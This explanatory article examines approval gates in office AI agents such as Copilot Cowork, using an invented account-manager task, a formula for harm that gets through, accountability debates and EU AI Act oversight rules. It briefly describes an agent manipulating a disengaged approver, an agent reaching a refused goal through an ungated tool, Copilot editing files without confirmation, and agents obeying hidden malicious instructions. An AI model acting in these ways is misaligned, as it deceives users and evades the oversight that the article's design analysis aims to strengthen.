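# Human approval in AI agents that write documents and send email

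## How an office agent carries out a task

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a file store. Office agents write documents, fill in spreadsheets, send email and book meetings on behalf of one person. Before some actions, such as sending an email, the agent's software stops and waits for the user's approval. These are called sensitive actions, and the point where the software stops is called an approval gate.

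Earlier office assistants mostly produced text. A user who asked for an email got a draft to copy, check and send. An agent can also send the email, which is its selling point. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), Microsoft promised customers "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation".

Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams. It entered a research preview with a limited set of customers on 9 March 2026, according to IDM's trade-press report *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*, and Microsoft released it worldwide on 16 June. Microsoft worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Microsoft's March announcement, *Copilot Cowork*, credits "the technology behind Claude Cowork", an agent that Anthropic had released for Mac in January and for Windows in February. Claude Cowork ran on the user's own computer,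 as Fortune (2026) reported in March, while Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, so a task continues after the user shuts the laptop.

Copilot Cowork ran on Anthropic's models at its June release. By November it also offered OpenAI's models, and preview customers could have it split a complex task among several models working in parallel. Nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 were using it by then, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

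### Tool calls

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. To act, the model needs tools, which are operations that a developer has made available to it, such as searching a mailbox, creating a file or sending a message. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, and it names the tool and supplies the inputs in a fixed format. A call to an email tool, for instance, would contain the recipients, subject line, text and attachments.

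Other software then does the work. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model determines when to call them. For tools that the developer's own software runs, the exchange goes round in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
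3. The software runs each call and records the result.
4. The software sends the whole conversation back to the model, now with the results added.
5. The model either makes further calls, which starts another round, or stops, usually because it has a final answer.

Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several searches can take place there before the developer's software receives anything back.

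An approval gate fits between the second and third steps, after the model has produced a complete request to send the email and before the email is sent. The software can carry out the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends always having a "human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. The protocol uses "should" for this recommendation, not the "must" it uses for firm requirements, and it leaves the design of the user's screen to whoever builds the product. A human in the loop has to consent before an action goes ahead. A human on the loop watches the system work and can step in, but the system doesn't wait for their consent. Copilot Cowork's user has both roles during a single task, because Cowork waits for a decision on sensitive actions and lets the user watch or interrupt the rest.

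### Drafting and sending

According to Microsoft's developer guidance, a program can create and send an Outlook email in one operation, or create a draft and send it later. Outlook puts drafts in the Drafts folder by default, and the program can add to them before sending. Creating a draft requires the Mail.ReadWrite permission. Sending an existing draft is a separate API call that requires the Mail.Send permission.

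A draft affects nobody outside the mailbox, and the user can correct it, leave it for later or delete it. A program loses control of a message almost immediately after sending it. Microsoft divides sending into seven steps, and the program that requested the email takes part only in the first, in which Outlook stores the message and confirms that it has accepted the request. The mail service then collects the message, moves the original to Sent Items, applies any policies the company's administrators have set, and routes a copy towards each recipient.

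The mail service notifies the sender when an address is invalid, but it does not catch a valid address that belongs to the wrong person. A message can also be rejected because of its content, but only if an administrator has written a policy that covers the case.

Getting a sent message back is harder still. According to Microsoft, Outlook can recall an email only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not yet opened it. An email to a customer at another company therefore cannot be recalled.

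### One task in Copilot Cowork

In an invented example, an account manager at a software company wants to go over the past quarter's support cases for one of her customers, a freight firm. She asks Copilot Cowork to create a two-page report and a spreadsheet on the cases, email both to three contacts at the firm, and schedule a follow-up call with them for the week after. She gives the full names of two contacts and refers to the third as "Anna in operations".

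The people, the firms and the agent's mistakes are fictional. The stages come from *Explore how Cowork works*, a Microsoft training page for users.

**The instruction.** The account manager types or speaks her request, and can attach files or point to particular people and meetings. She may also begin in Copilot Chat, which has shared a starting page, Home, with Cowork since November 2026. Copilot may recommend moving a more complex request from Chat to Cowork, and moves it if the user agrees (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Microsoft advises users to be specific about recipients, format and the result they want, because the agent can misread an ambiguous instruction. For example, "Anna in operations" is ambiguous if the account manager deals with more than one Anna.

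Cowork breaks the request into steps. Here, they might be to find the case records, work out the totals, build the spreadsheet, write the report, look up the contacts, compose the email, find a time for the call and send the invitation. It finds material using Work IQ, Microsoft's system for drawing on a user's emails, files, chats, meetings and calendar, and on signals such as whom the user works with most. The case records may be in a shared file, or in a customer-service system that Cowork can reach through a plugin (an add-on that links it to other software).

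Cowork does all of this within the account manager's own permissions. It can open only what her account can open, and it cannot read files that exist only on her laptop. It also acts under her identity, so the customer sees her as the sender of the email. IDM's report cites a security firm, Pragatix, which pointed out that Cowork has no separate identity when it sends an email or changes a file.

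If Cowork needs more information, it can ask her a question and offer a set of answers. She can pick one, type her own or select Skip, which tells Cowork to continue with the information it already has. In the example, Cowork asks which months she means by the past quarter but does not ask about Anna.

A skill is a capability that Cowork loads for one kind of work. Microsoft's *Application card*, a document on the product's uses and limits, lists built-in skills for Word, Excel, email, scheduling and research, among others. Users can add up to 50 of their own. Each has a text file with a name, a description and instructions, plus optional reference files. The account manager's task requires the Excel, Word, email and scheduling skills. As each one loads, a short message appears in the conversation, such as "Preparing to compose emails".

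While the agent works, it posts brief updates in the conversation. Microsoft gives "Composing your email" and "Creating your presentation" as examples. The account manager can follow the updates, pause the task or do something else. According to Microsoft's manual, some background operations in the April 2026 preview version, such as running scripts, did not get their own updates.

The agent makes two mistakes during these steps. It takes "Anna in operations" to mean an Anna who works in operations at another of the account manager's customers, and addresses the email to her. It also writes in the report that there are nine unresolved cases, because it leaves out five marked "escalated". The case records and the spreadsheet both show 14.

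Both mistakes are plausible. Microsoft tests whether Cowork completes a task with the right recipients, content and other details. The application card lists incorrect recipients and unsupported claims in generated content among the poor outcomes that Microsoft's evaluators look for.

**The approval dialog.** When Cowork reaches the email, it stops and opens a dialog with a preview of the action, in this case the draft email and its recipients, above buttons to send or cancel. If the account manager is away from her desk, the task waits for her, and her task list marks it as needing input. Cowork sends the email if she selects Send. If she selects Cancel, it drops the email and continues with the rest of the request. The invitation to the follow-up call is also a sensitive action, so it opens another dialog.

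One of the email's three recipient addresses is wrong, and the attached report has a wrong figure on its second page.

The finished report and spreadsheet appear in a panel beside the conversation, where the account manager can preview or download them. Cowork also saves them to her OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, where she can still change the nine to a 14. If she has already selected Send, two people at the freight firm and one at another company have their own copies of the report, and Outlook cannot recall those.

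## The supervised-collaborator model and the argument for it

The account manager's task follows the supervised-collaborator model, in which the agent does the work and the user approves sensitive actions and reviews the results.

A good way to distinguish the supervised-collaborator model from others is to compare what happens if the user does nothing. With an assistant that only drafts, the user has some text, but no customer receives it until she addresses an email and sends it herself. Under the supervised-collaborator model, the email also stays unsent, but it is complete and she can send it with one click. With an agent that the user only observes, the email is sent unless she steps in first.

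An agent whose user only approves its actions is harder to distinguish from a supervised collaborator, because both can show the same approval dialog. They differ in the rest of the task. The approving user hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone, while a supervising user also follows the work, corrects its course and checks what the agent produced.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they keep the agent, its tools and the request (a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States) the same and vary only what the user does.

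The right-hand column below applies their roles to the account manager's email.

| User's role | What the user does | The email to the freight firm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | She writes it, and the agent suggests wording |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's output, can take over | She and the agent divide the task, and either can write the email |
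| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks what the customer cares about and revises the draft from her comments |
| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and supplies what the agent lacks, such as a password | The agent finishes the email and waits for her to select Send |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent sends it, and she finds it in the log |

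The step from consultant to approver is smaller than it looks in a table. In Feng and colleagues' example, when the user is a consultant, the agent asks what they want from the final report. When the user is an approver, the agent picks a format and asks for a yes or no. The approver still decides, but the agent chooses the question.

Cowork has features of several levels. The account manager can edit the finished files, as a collaborator would, and can answer questions and send new instructions halfway through, as a consultant would. For the email, she is an approver. The collaborator and consultant roles are optional, because she can ignore the progress updates and never open the report. If she only answers dialogs, she is an approver in practice. The case for the model therefore depends mostly on the approval gate, the one place where the agent needs her answer before it can send anything.

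The word "collaborator" can mislead because Feng and colleagues use it for the user, while in "supervised collaborator" it refers to the agent. A scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 also uses it for the AI's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes that scale's "collaborator" level as a co-equal partnership in which person and AI coordinate goals and tasks. Cowork's user sets the goal and makes the final decision on sensitive actions, so the partnership is not equal in that sense.

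Scales like these are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea work. The framework, which companies use to sort their own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

### What Microsoft claims for approval

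In its application card, Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and says it "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". In its FAQ from the preview period, Microsoft made the narrower promise that Cowork "doesn't execute sensitive actions without your explicit consent".

These promises differ because Microsoft chooses which kinds of action to label "sensitive", while whether an action is irreversible depends on its effect. The promise about irreversible actions holds only if Microsoft labels every one of them sensitive.

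Consent also requires less than an informed decision. If the account manager selects Send without noticing the wrong Anna, she has explicitly consented to the email, and Microsoft has kept its promise.

Besides approval, Microsoft's application card lists limits on what Cowork can access, filters for harmful content and controls for pausing or cancelling a task. Microsoft also tested whether an attacker could manipulate Cowork into acting without proper approval, but the card doesn't give the results. The card warns of overreliance, where users accept incorrect or incomplete output, mainly because mistakes "may be hard to detect".

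### The argument in four premises

Microsoft does not set out its reasoning step by step. For approval to keep delegated work safe, though, four things have to be true:

1. Harmful actions reach a gate.
2. The prompt shows what is wrong.
3. The user notices and refuses.
4. The refusal stops the action.

If all four held every time, no harmful action would take effect. The argument is appealing largely because it requires so little of the agent. The agent may misread an instruction, invent a fact or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but in each case the person who knows what she wanted sees the action before it affects anyone else. If she leaves a dialog unanswered, the only consequence is a delay.

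**Harmful actions reach a gate.** This premise requires a list of sensitive actions that covers every kind of action capable of serious harm, and the agent must have no way to get the same result without passing a gate. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably decide for itself which actions are consequential. A fixed rule in the software, such as stopping at every request to send an email, doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, but it covers only the actions that the developers thought of. The premise holds in the example because both of Cowork's mistakes are in an email that stops at a gate.

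For approval to catch a mistake, the preview must be accurate and must also show the mistake in a form that this particular user can recognise. The preview shows the wrong Anna's address, and the account manager will probably spot it if it ends in another company's name, but if it is a personal address, she may have no way of telling. The wrong number of unresolved cases is on the second page of an attachment, so a preview of the email and its recipients doesn't show it. She could open the report and check it against the spreadsheet, but that is a separate task from answering the prompt.

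To notice a problem and refuse approval, the user needs time, attention, enough knowledge of the task, and the willingness to hold up work that looks finished. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about approvers, since a disengaged user may take less care over each approval. They also ask how a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. That would be harder to guard against than ordinary errors, such as a wrong email address, because the agent could become more persuasive after being caught.

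**The refusal stops the action.** This is the most secure of the four premises, since an email that the software never sends cannot reach anyone. But refusing prevents the harm only if it has not happened before the approval request and the agent does not later cause it by other means. If the account manager cancels the email because it is addressed to Anna, the report still contains the wrong figure, and the invitation in the next dialog may be addressed to her too.

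### How much harm gets through

In practice each premise holds some of the time, and a short formula combines them:

**harm that gets through = e × (1 − c × v × d)**

Here *e* is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions that reach a gate, and *v* is the share of those reaching a gate whose fault is visible in the prompt. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong actions with visible faults that the user refuses. The product *c* × *v* × *d* is the share of wrong actions that the gate stops, and the rest take effect. The formula assumes that the fourth premise always holds. If only a share *s* of refusals worked, the product would be *c* × *v* × *d* × *s*.

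Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, with invented values of 2% for *e*, 0.9 for *c*, 0.8 for *v* and 0.5 for *d*. Twenty actions are wrong, and 18 of them reach a gate. The fault is visible in 14.4 of those 18, and the user refuses half of the 14.4, or 7.2. The remaining 12.8 wrong actions, about 13 of the 20, take effect.

Of the 12.8, 2 never reached a gate, 3.6 reached one but had a fault that the prompt did not show, and the user approved the other 7.2 even though the prompt showed the fault.

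Changing one value at a time shows where improvement would help most:

| Change | Wrong actions that take effect, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8 |
| Every wrong action reaches a gate (*c* = 1) | 12.0 |
| Every fault at a gate is visible (*v* = 1) | 11.0 |
| The user refuses every visible fault (*d* = 1) | 5.6 |
| The agent is wrong half as often (*e* = 1%) | 6.4 |

With these values, adding more gates does very little, because the user lets through half of what she could catch. But even a perfect user would let through 5.6 wrong actions that she had no chance to judge from the prompt. Because *c*, *v* and *d* are multiplied together, the gate would stop only 73% of wrong actions even if each were 0.9, and stopping 95% would require all three to be above 0.98.

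The gate in this example cuts the share of actions that are wrong and take effect from 2% to 1.28%. A moderate improvement in the agent, to an error rate of 1.28%, would reduce harm by the same amount without a gate.

The formula also shows that some user roles differ little in effect. With an observer, *c* is zero, so all the harm gets through. With an approver who agrees to everything, *d* is zero and the result is the same. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about company safety tests of whether an agent can earn money on its own. They argue that an agent that fails such a test, but could earn the money with one simple approval from a user, poses similar risks to an agent that passes.

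The formula is exact when applied to past actions, because each share applies only to the actions left over from the step before. Prediction is harder because a detection rate has to come from experiments on people, and a rate measured on obvious faults in one product may not hold for subtle faults in another. The values can also affect one another. A user who rarely finds a mistake may read less carefully, so a fall in *e* could lower *d*. Standing permissions lower *c*, because later actions of the same kind skip the prompt.

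The formula also leaves out severity. A misaddressed meeting invitation and a wrong price sent to 100 customers each count as one wrong action. So a company could reasonably accept a poor overall figure if its gates worked well on the few actions that could do serious damage.

Feng and colleagues propose a test to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with a user who also gives advice, stopping once it reaches a target success rate. The difference in success rate between the first two rounds could also help estimate how much approval adds, provided that the user did not know in advance which actions were wrong.

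### Who answers for the harm

Microsoft tells users twice in *Get started with Cowork* (2026), a support page for work and personal accounts, that "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." The page also warns that Copilot may misinterpret instructions or be deceived by hidden ones, but makes no exception for those cases. It does not explain how an employee and her employer share the responsibility.

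In its Copilot terms of use for personal use, Microsoft defines "Actions" as automated tasks that Copilot carries out at the user's request. Office Watch, a news site about Microsoft's office software, reports that the terms make customers responsible for those actions and considers this a standard legal disclaimer.

Critics argue that such arrangements put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

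One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Two days earlier, workers had left other valves closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed the valves' position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

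The control room failed at the second of the four premises, but the press blamed the operators for failing at the third. The same could happen on a small scale at the freight firm. If the customer complains about the wrong figure, the record will show that the account manager selected Send, but it is less likely to show that the dialog gave her no sign of the mistake.

Green (2021) makes a related criticism of laws and policies, based on a survey of 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in decisions. Green found two flaws. First, people are unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025),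 Green later said that oversight fails partly because overseers have many cases to review and little time.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification. A company could adopt the first step and ask for measured values of *c*, *v* and *d* before giving an agent to its staff.

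A good reply to Elish and Green is that the person who delegates work to an office agent chose to delegate it and can refuse the result. Operators at a nuclear plant do not choose their instruments, and an official who checks an algorithm's decisions has usually had no say in buying it. The account manager could have written the email herself. Unlike an operator responding to an alarm, she can take the time to open the attachment before deciding, because the dialog waits for her. She also benefits from the time saved. If she did not have to answer for the email, she would have less reason to read it.

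That reply is convincing for the faults she could see. In the worked example, it covers the 7.2 wrong actions that the user approved when the fault was visible. It is weaker for the other 5.6, because Microsoft or her employer decided which actions need approval, and Microsoft decided what the dialog shows. She might have found some of those faults by checking every attachment, but she would then have lost much of the time saved.

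Her choice may not be entirely free either. If her employer sets a workload that assumes she uses the agent, she is in much the same position as Green's overseers. The woman who receives the freight firm's report by mistake made no choice at all.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duty of human oversight on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

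The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
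- intervene, or stop the system safely.

An approval gate with a Cancel button partly satisfies the last two. For an email to another company, the reviewer must be able to override the agent before it sends the message. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch three quarters.

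Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because a user can know about the bias and still approve too quickly when busy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, a system's design and the context in which people use it. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, do have duties, including ensuring that overseers have the necessary competence, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

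Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and workforce management, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second is AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Sending a customer a report on support cases is in neither group. An office agent could be covered if a manager used it to screen job applicants or evaluate staff, although Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that not every system in the listed sectors is high-risk.

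The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

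## Approval gates: which actions stop and what the user sees

At an approval gate in Copilot Cowork, the user sees a dialog with a preview and a few buttons. The agent's software runs some of the model's tool calls immediately and holds others until the user responds.

### How the software holds an action

A developer first marks certain tools as needing approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for people who build agents on that company's servers, gives the example of a tool that opens a new issue in a software project. With an email tool, the sequence would be:

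1. The model produces a complete call to the email tool.
2. The software recognises the tool as one that needs approval. It records the call and its inputs but does not run it.
3. The user sees the pending call in a dialog and approves or refuses it.
4. After an approval, the software runs the recorded call. After a refusal, it drops the call.

Microsoft's toolkit for developers works much the same way. According to *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*, the agent's run ends before the tool does anything, and the developer's program receives a list of pending calls.

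The user can take hours or days to answer, so the software has to save the unfinished task. In Cloudflare's design for agents that work by writing code, the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls, and the program stops when it reaches one that needs approval. Once the user approves, the software restarts the program from the top, uses the recorded results of the calls that already finished instead of repeating them, and then runs the approved call. In the account manager's task, this would keep the agent from creating a second spreadsheet. But an email she approved on Monday would still have Friday's figures, even if the freight firm had opened another case over the weekend.

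The software also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Spring AI Community's *Approve a Tool in Chat (Human-in-the-Loop)* describes a chat program that treats a tool call as refused if nobody answers within two minutes. One of Cloudflare's examples waits seven days, then reports an error and escalates to a manager. Cowork marks the task as needing input and waits. In all three, the action runs only after explicit approval.

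A refusal stops one tool call, but the model may still pursue the same goal. In Spring AI Community's example, the software sends the model a message that the user declined and that it should not retry. The model then tries another approach or reports that it could not finish. The new approach may be harmless, such as saving the email as a draft, but it could also be a Teams message with the same report attached. The user could refuse that message only if posting in Teams also required approval.

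### Why an instruction to ask is weaker

If a developer replaces the approval gate with an instruction to ask before sending anything, the model may still send without asking. It processes the instruction as text alongside the user's request and everything else the agent has read, and it can misjudge whether the instruction applies. For example, the account manager asked Cowork to email the report, and a model could reasonably take that as permission to send it. Text hidden in a message can also mislead an agent into actions its user never wanted.

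If the model can reach the mailbox only through tool calls, a gate can check each call against the same list, whatever led the model to make it. Microsoft (2026) called this kind of check a "deterministic guardrail", independent of the agent's instructions, when it announced approvals for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. But a gate on the email tool does not stop the model from sending a message through another tool that is not marked for approval.

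Microsoft's application card for Cowork lists the approval system separately from the instructions that guide the model, which suggests that Cowork's gate is in the software. A complaint posted in April, during the preview period, also suggests this. In *Cowork can't send emails?*, VirginiaH1 (2026) reported that a test email to the user's own address was sent, but emails to other people were not. Cowork told the user to approve them, but the approval dialog never appeared. Cowork said the platform had blocked the emails before the dialog could open. An agent's own account is weak evidence of the cause, but the fault did not let the emails go out without approval.

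### The choices in Cowork's dialog

The main button in Cowork's dialog is labeled with the action, such as Send, Post or Create. Selecting it allows that action once, according to Microsoft's user manual. A dropdown beside it lets the user skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation.

When several actions are waiting, the user can approve them together with Approve All. If the email and the meeting invitation were both pending, the account manager could send both to the wrong Anna with one click.

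Clicking Cancel drops the action, and Cowork continues with the rest of the request. That works well when the parts of a task are independent, but in this task they depend on each other. If the account manager cancels the email because it is addressed to the wrong Anna, Cowork may still propose a call about a report that the freight firm never received. To end the whole task, she needs to use a different Cancel button, among the conversation controls.

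The manual lists no button for correcting an action. With the choices it describes, the account manager would have to cancel the email and type a new message identifying the right Anna. Microsoft may have added a quicker way. Windows 11 Forum's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) links to a Microsoft support page on how to "approve, change, or cancel" actions before they run.

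Cowork's approval dialog shows a preview of an email, Teams message or meeting. For some other actions, it shows only a summary of what Cowork plans to do. Software can build a preview directly from the inputs of the tool call, so the user reads the same words as the recipients. A summary is a separate text, and if a model writes it, it can be wrong or leave something out. Microsoft does not specify how Cowork produces its summaries.

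In Cowork, a user who doubts a summary can select Show parameters to see the action's technical details. This is close to Cloudflare's advice that developers show users exactly what an action will do, including all of its inputs. But Cowork hides the details by default, and an office worker may not know how to read them.

The account manager's preview lists the recipients, including the wrong Anna. The manager is more likely to spot the mistake if the dialog shows full addresses rather than only names, but Microsoft doesn't document which it shows. If it shows only names, Anna's entry would probably look right, and her address might be visible only under Show parameters.

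According to Microsoft's training page, the dialog shows the "full content" of an email, but the documentation does not specify whether this includes attached files. If the dialog leaves attachments out, the account manager can select Send without ever seeing the wrong figure, because no documented step requires her to open the report first.

### Which actions count as sensitive

Microsoft's published lists of actions that need approval differ. *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), a notice to customers from 30 March, has one of the longest. *Copilot Cowork common questions*, a help page, lists only emails, Teams posts and scheduled meetings. The application card lists sensitive actions in several places, but only the list in its section on safety measures includes modifying files.

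| Microsoft document | Messages | Meetings | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to customers, March 2026 | Sending emails or Teams messages | Scheduling, declining or rescheduling | Editing or moving |
| FAQ from the preview period | Sending emails, posting in Teams | Not listed | Modifying |
| Application card, features | Sending emails, posting in Teams | Scheduling | Not listed |
| Application card, safety measures | Sending emails, posting messages | Scheduling | Modifying |
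| Training page | Sending emails, posting in Teams | Scheduling | Sharing |
| Support page, August 2026 | Sending emails or messages | Not listed | Writing or deleting |
| Common questions | Sending emails, posting in Teams | Scheduling | Not listed |

Most of these lists give examples, so an action missing from one may still have a gate. Sending an email is on every list, so its gate is the safest to rely on. Gates for file actions are the least certain.

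The most recent documents do not settle the matter. In August, Microsoft's support page said the product would ask for permission before "certain actions, including writing files". A month later, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) told users, "You approve each action before it happens." Taken literally, that would include every search of the user's files, which is not how Microsoft describes the product elsewhere. In November, *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) listed editing Office files in OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's file store for teams) among the actions whose prompts a user can turn off for one conversation, which implies that these edits trigger a prompt unless the user turns it off.

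Editing a file is also different from creating one. If creating a file needs approval, the account manager sees four dialogs during her task, for the spreadsheet, the report, the email and the invitation. Otherwise, she sees only the last two.

The support page also names five broad categories: payments, personal information submitted to websites, actions involving other people, changes to accounts, and sensitive matters such as health or government forms. Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks*, which covers a different agent, lists the same five almost word for word. Deleting files is one example under changes to accounts, although the support page also says Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. The categories therefore seem to be a general policy and a poor guide to which of Cowork's tools have a gate.

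Approval rules can also differ between Microsoft products. IT之家's *IT 管理员称微软 Copilot 可擅自修改企业 OneDrive / SharePoint 文件，恐引合规风险*, a Chinese news report from 28 November, relays an administrator's complaint that when users typed an instruction, Copilot could find and edit a file in OneDrive or SharePoint without asking them to confirm the change. The administrator said this happened even with Cowork turned off and automatic approval of Copilot's actions disabled. If a company relies on Cowork's gate to protect its files, employees may therefore still be able to change them through Copilot without a confirmation step.

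### Four hard cases

When Cowork saves a new report to a folder that the account manager's whole department uses, her colleagues can read it at once and may quote a wrong figure from it. A gate on sharing would miss this save because the colleagues already had access to the folder. A gate on all file writing would catch it, but would also stop every harmless save, such as one to her own OneDrive, where a new report affects nobody else. Moving an existing file into the shared folder has the same effect as saving a new one there, and only the March notice lists moving.

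Blocking out an hour in the account manager's calendar affects only her, but adding the freight firm's staff sends them an invitation. Most of the lists of actions that need approval mention only scheduling, if they mention meetings at all. Cowork can also resolve conflicts by declining meetings and sending the organiser a note with the reason. Microsoft listed declining as an action that needs approval in March. Later lists leave it out, though it fits the support page's category of actions involving other people.

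A mail rule is an instruction that a mailbox applies to future messages, such as moving every email from one sender to a folder. None of the lists in the table includes mail rules, but Microsoft's manual describes a detailed approval card that shows exactly what a rule will do. The card is important because a single approval can have effects for months. If a user mistakenly approves a rule that forwards incoming email to another address, the mailbox forwards each message without another request from Cowork, so the user sees no later dialog that could reveal the mistake.

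A reply-all needs approval because it sends an email, but a mistake can be hard to spot in the preview. A reply to one colleague and a reply to 40 people can have the same text and the same Send button, and differ only in the list of recipients. A user who concentrates on the wording may not notice that the recipients are wrong.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. In all four cases, the tool's name is a poor guide to the harm. Checking the name can catch some irreversible actions, but the software also has to examine the inputs to recognise high stakes or unusual behaviour.

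Some checks on inputs would be simple. Software could count the recipients of a reply, look up who can open a folder before saving to it, or compare the recipients' addresses with one another. In the account manager's email, two addresses belong to the freight firm and the third to another company, which is a good reason to ask whether the third is right. Comparing addresses would not catch the mistake if the wrong Anna worked in another department of the freight firm.

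Microsoft has a broader rule for connectors, which link Cowork to other companies' products such as Jira and Notion. According to Heil, every connector tool that writes, updates or deletes data needs approval by default. A card shows the user the tool, the connector and the details Cowork is about to send. New tools of this kind also need approval, and tools that the other company changes need it again. The rule stops trivial edits as well as serious ones, but nobody has to predict which edits will be serious.

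Developers of some Copilot plugins have more say in which actions need approval, because they can flag each operation as consequential or not. In one version of its guidance page, Microsoft says the flag determines whether users can choose to always allow the operation. In another version, Microsoft says it determines whether Copilot asks for confirmation at all after the first use. If the second version is correct, a developer can remove an approval gate by setting this one flag wrongly.

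### Other ways to ask

The simplest alternative to a Send button is a draft. Cowork's email skill can save one, and the user can then open it in Outlook, correct an address, read the attachment and send it herself. The draft contains the same text as the preview would, but she can edit it and sees it in a program she already uses for email. A company that builds its own agent can also withhold the permission to send, so that the agent cannot send a message through that mailbox even if the model makes a mistake or the list of gates has a gap. Drafts take a little more of the user's time for each email, and a scheduled task cannot finish while she is away.

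According to Bengio and colleagues, Operator, OpenAI's 2025 web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, declined some high-risk tasks, and had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. In watch mode, the user had to actively supervise the agent.

Unlike a gate, watch mode lets the user object to an action that no developer thought to put on a list. But she has to be present as long as the agent is in her mailbox, when the main attraction of an agent like Cowork is that she can do something else. She also has to react before the agent acts, whereas an approval dialog waits for her answer.

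Microsoft's August support page describes another option, in which Cowork can hand control back to the user for a required sign-in, a purchase or a booking. She then completes the step herself, seeing the real page instead of a description of it.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two kinds of check. Bengio and colleagues describe the first, user confirmation, as a straightforward approval of the proposed action. The second, return of control, lets a person change the inputs or add information before the action runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, similarly lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call.

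With either of these designs, the account manager could replace Anna's address and let the rest of the email go ahead. Editing also makes it easier to act on a doubt. If the only choices are yes and no, a user who notices a clumsy sentence or a missing recipient has to stop the email and explain the problem to the agent, and may decide not to bother. But editing does not help with a fault the user cannot see, so the wrong figure in the attachment would still go out unless the account manager opened the file.

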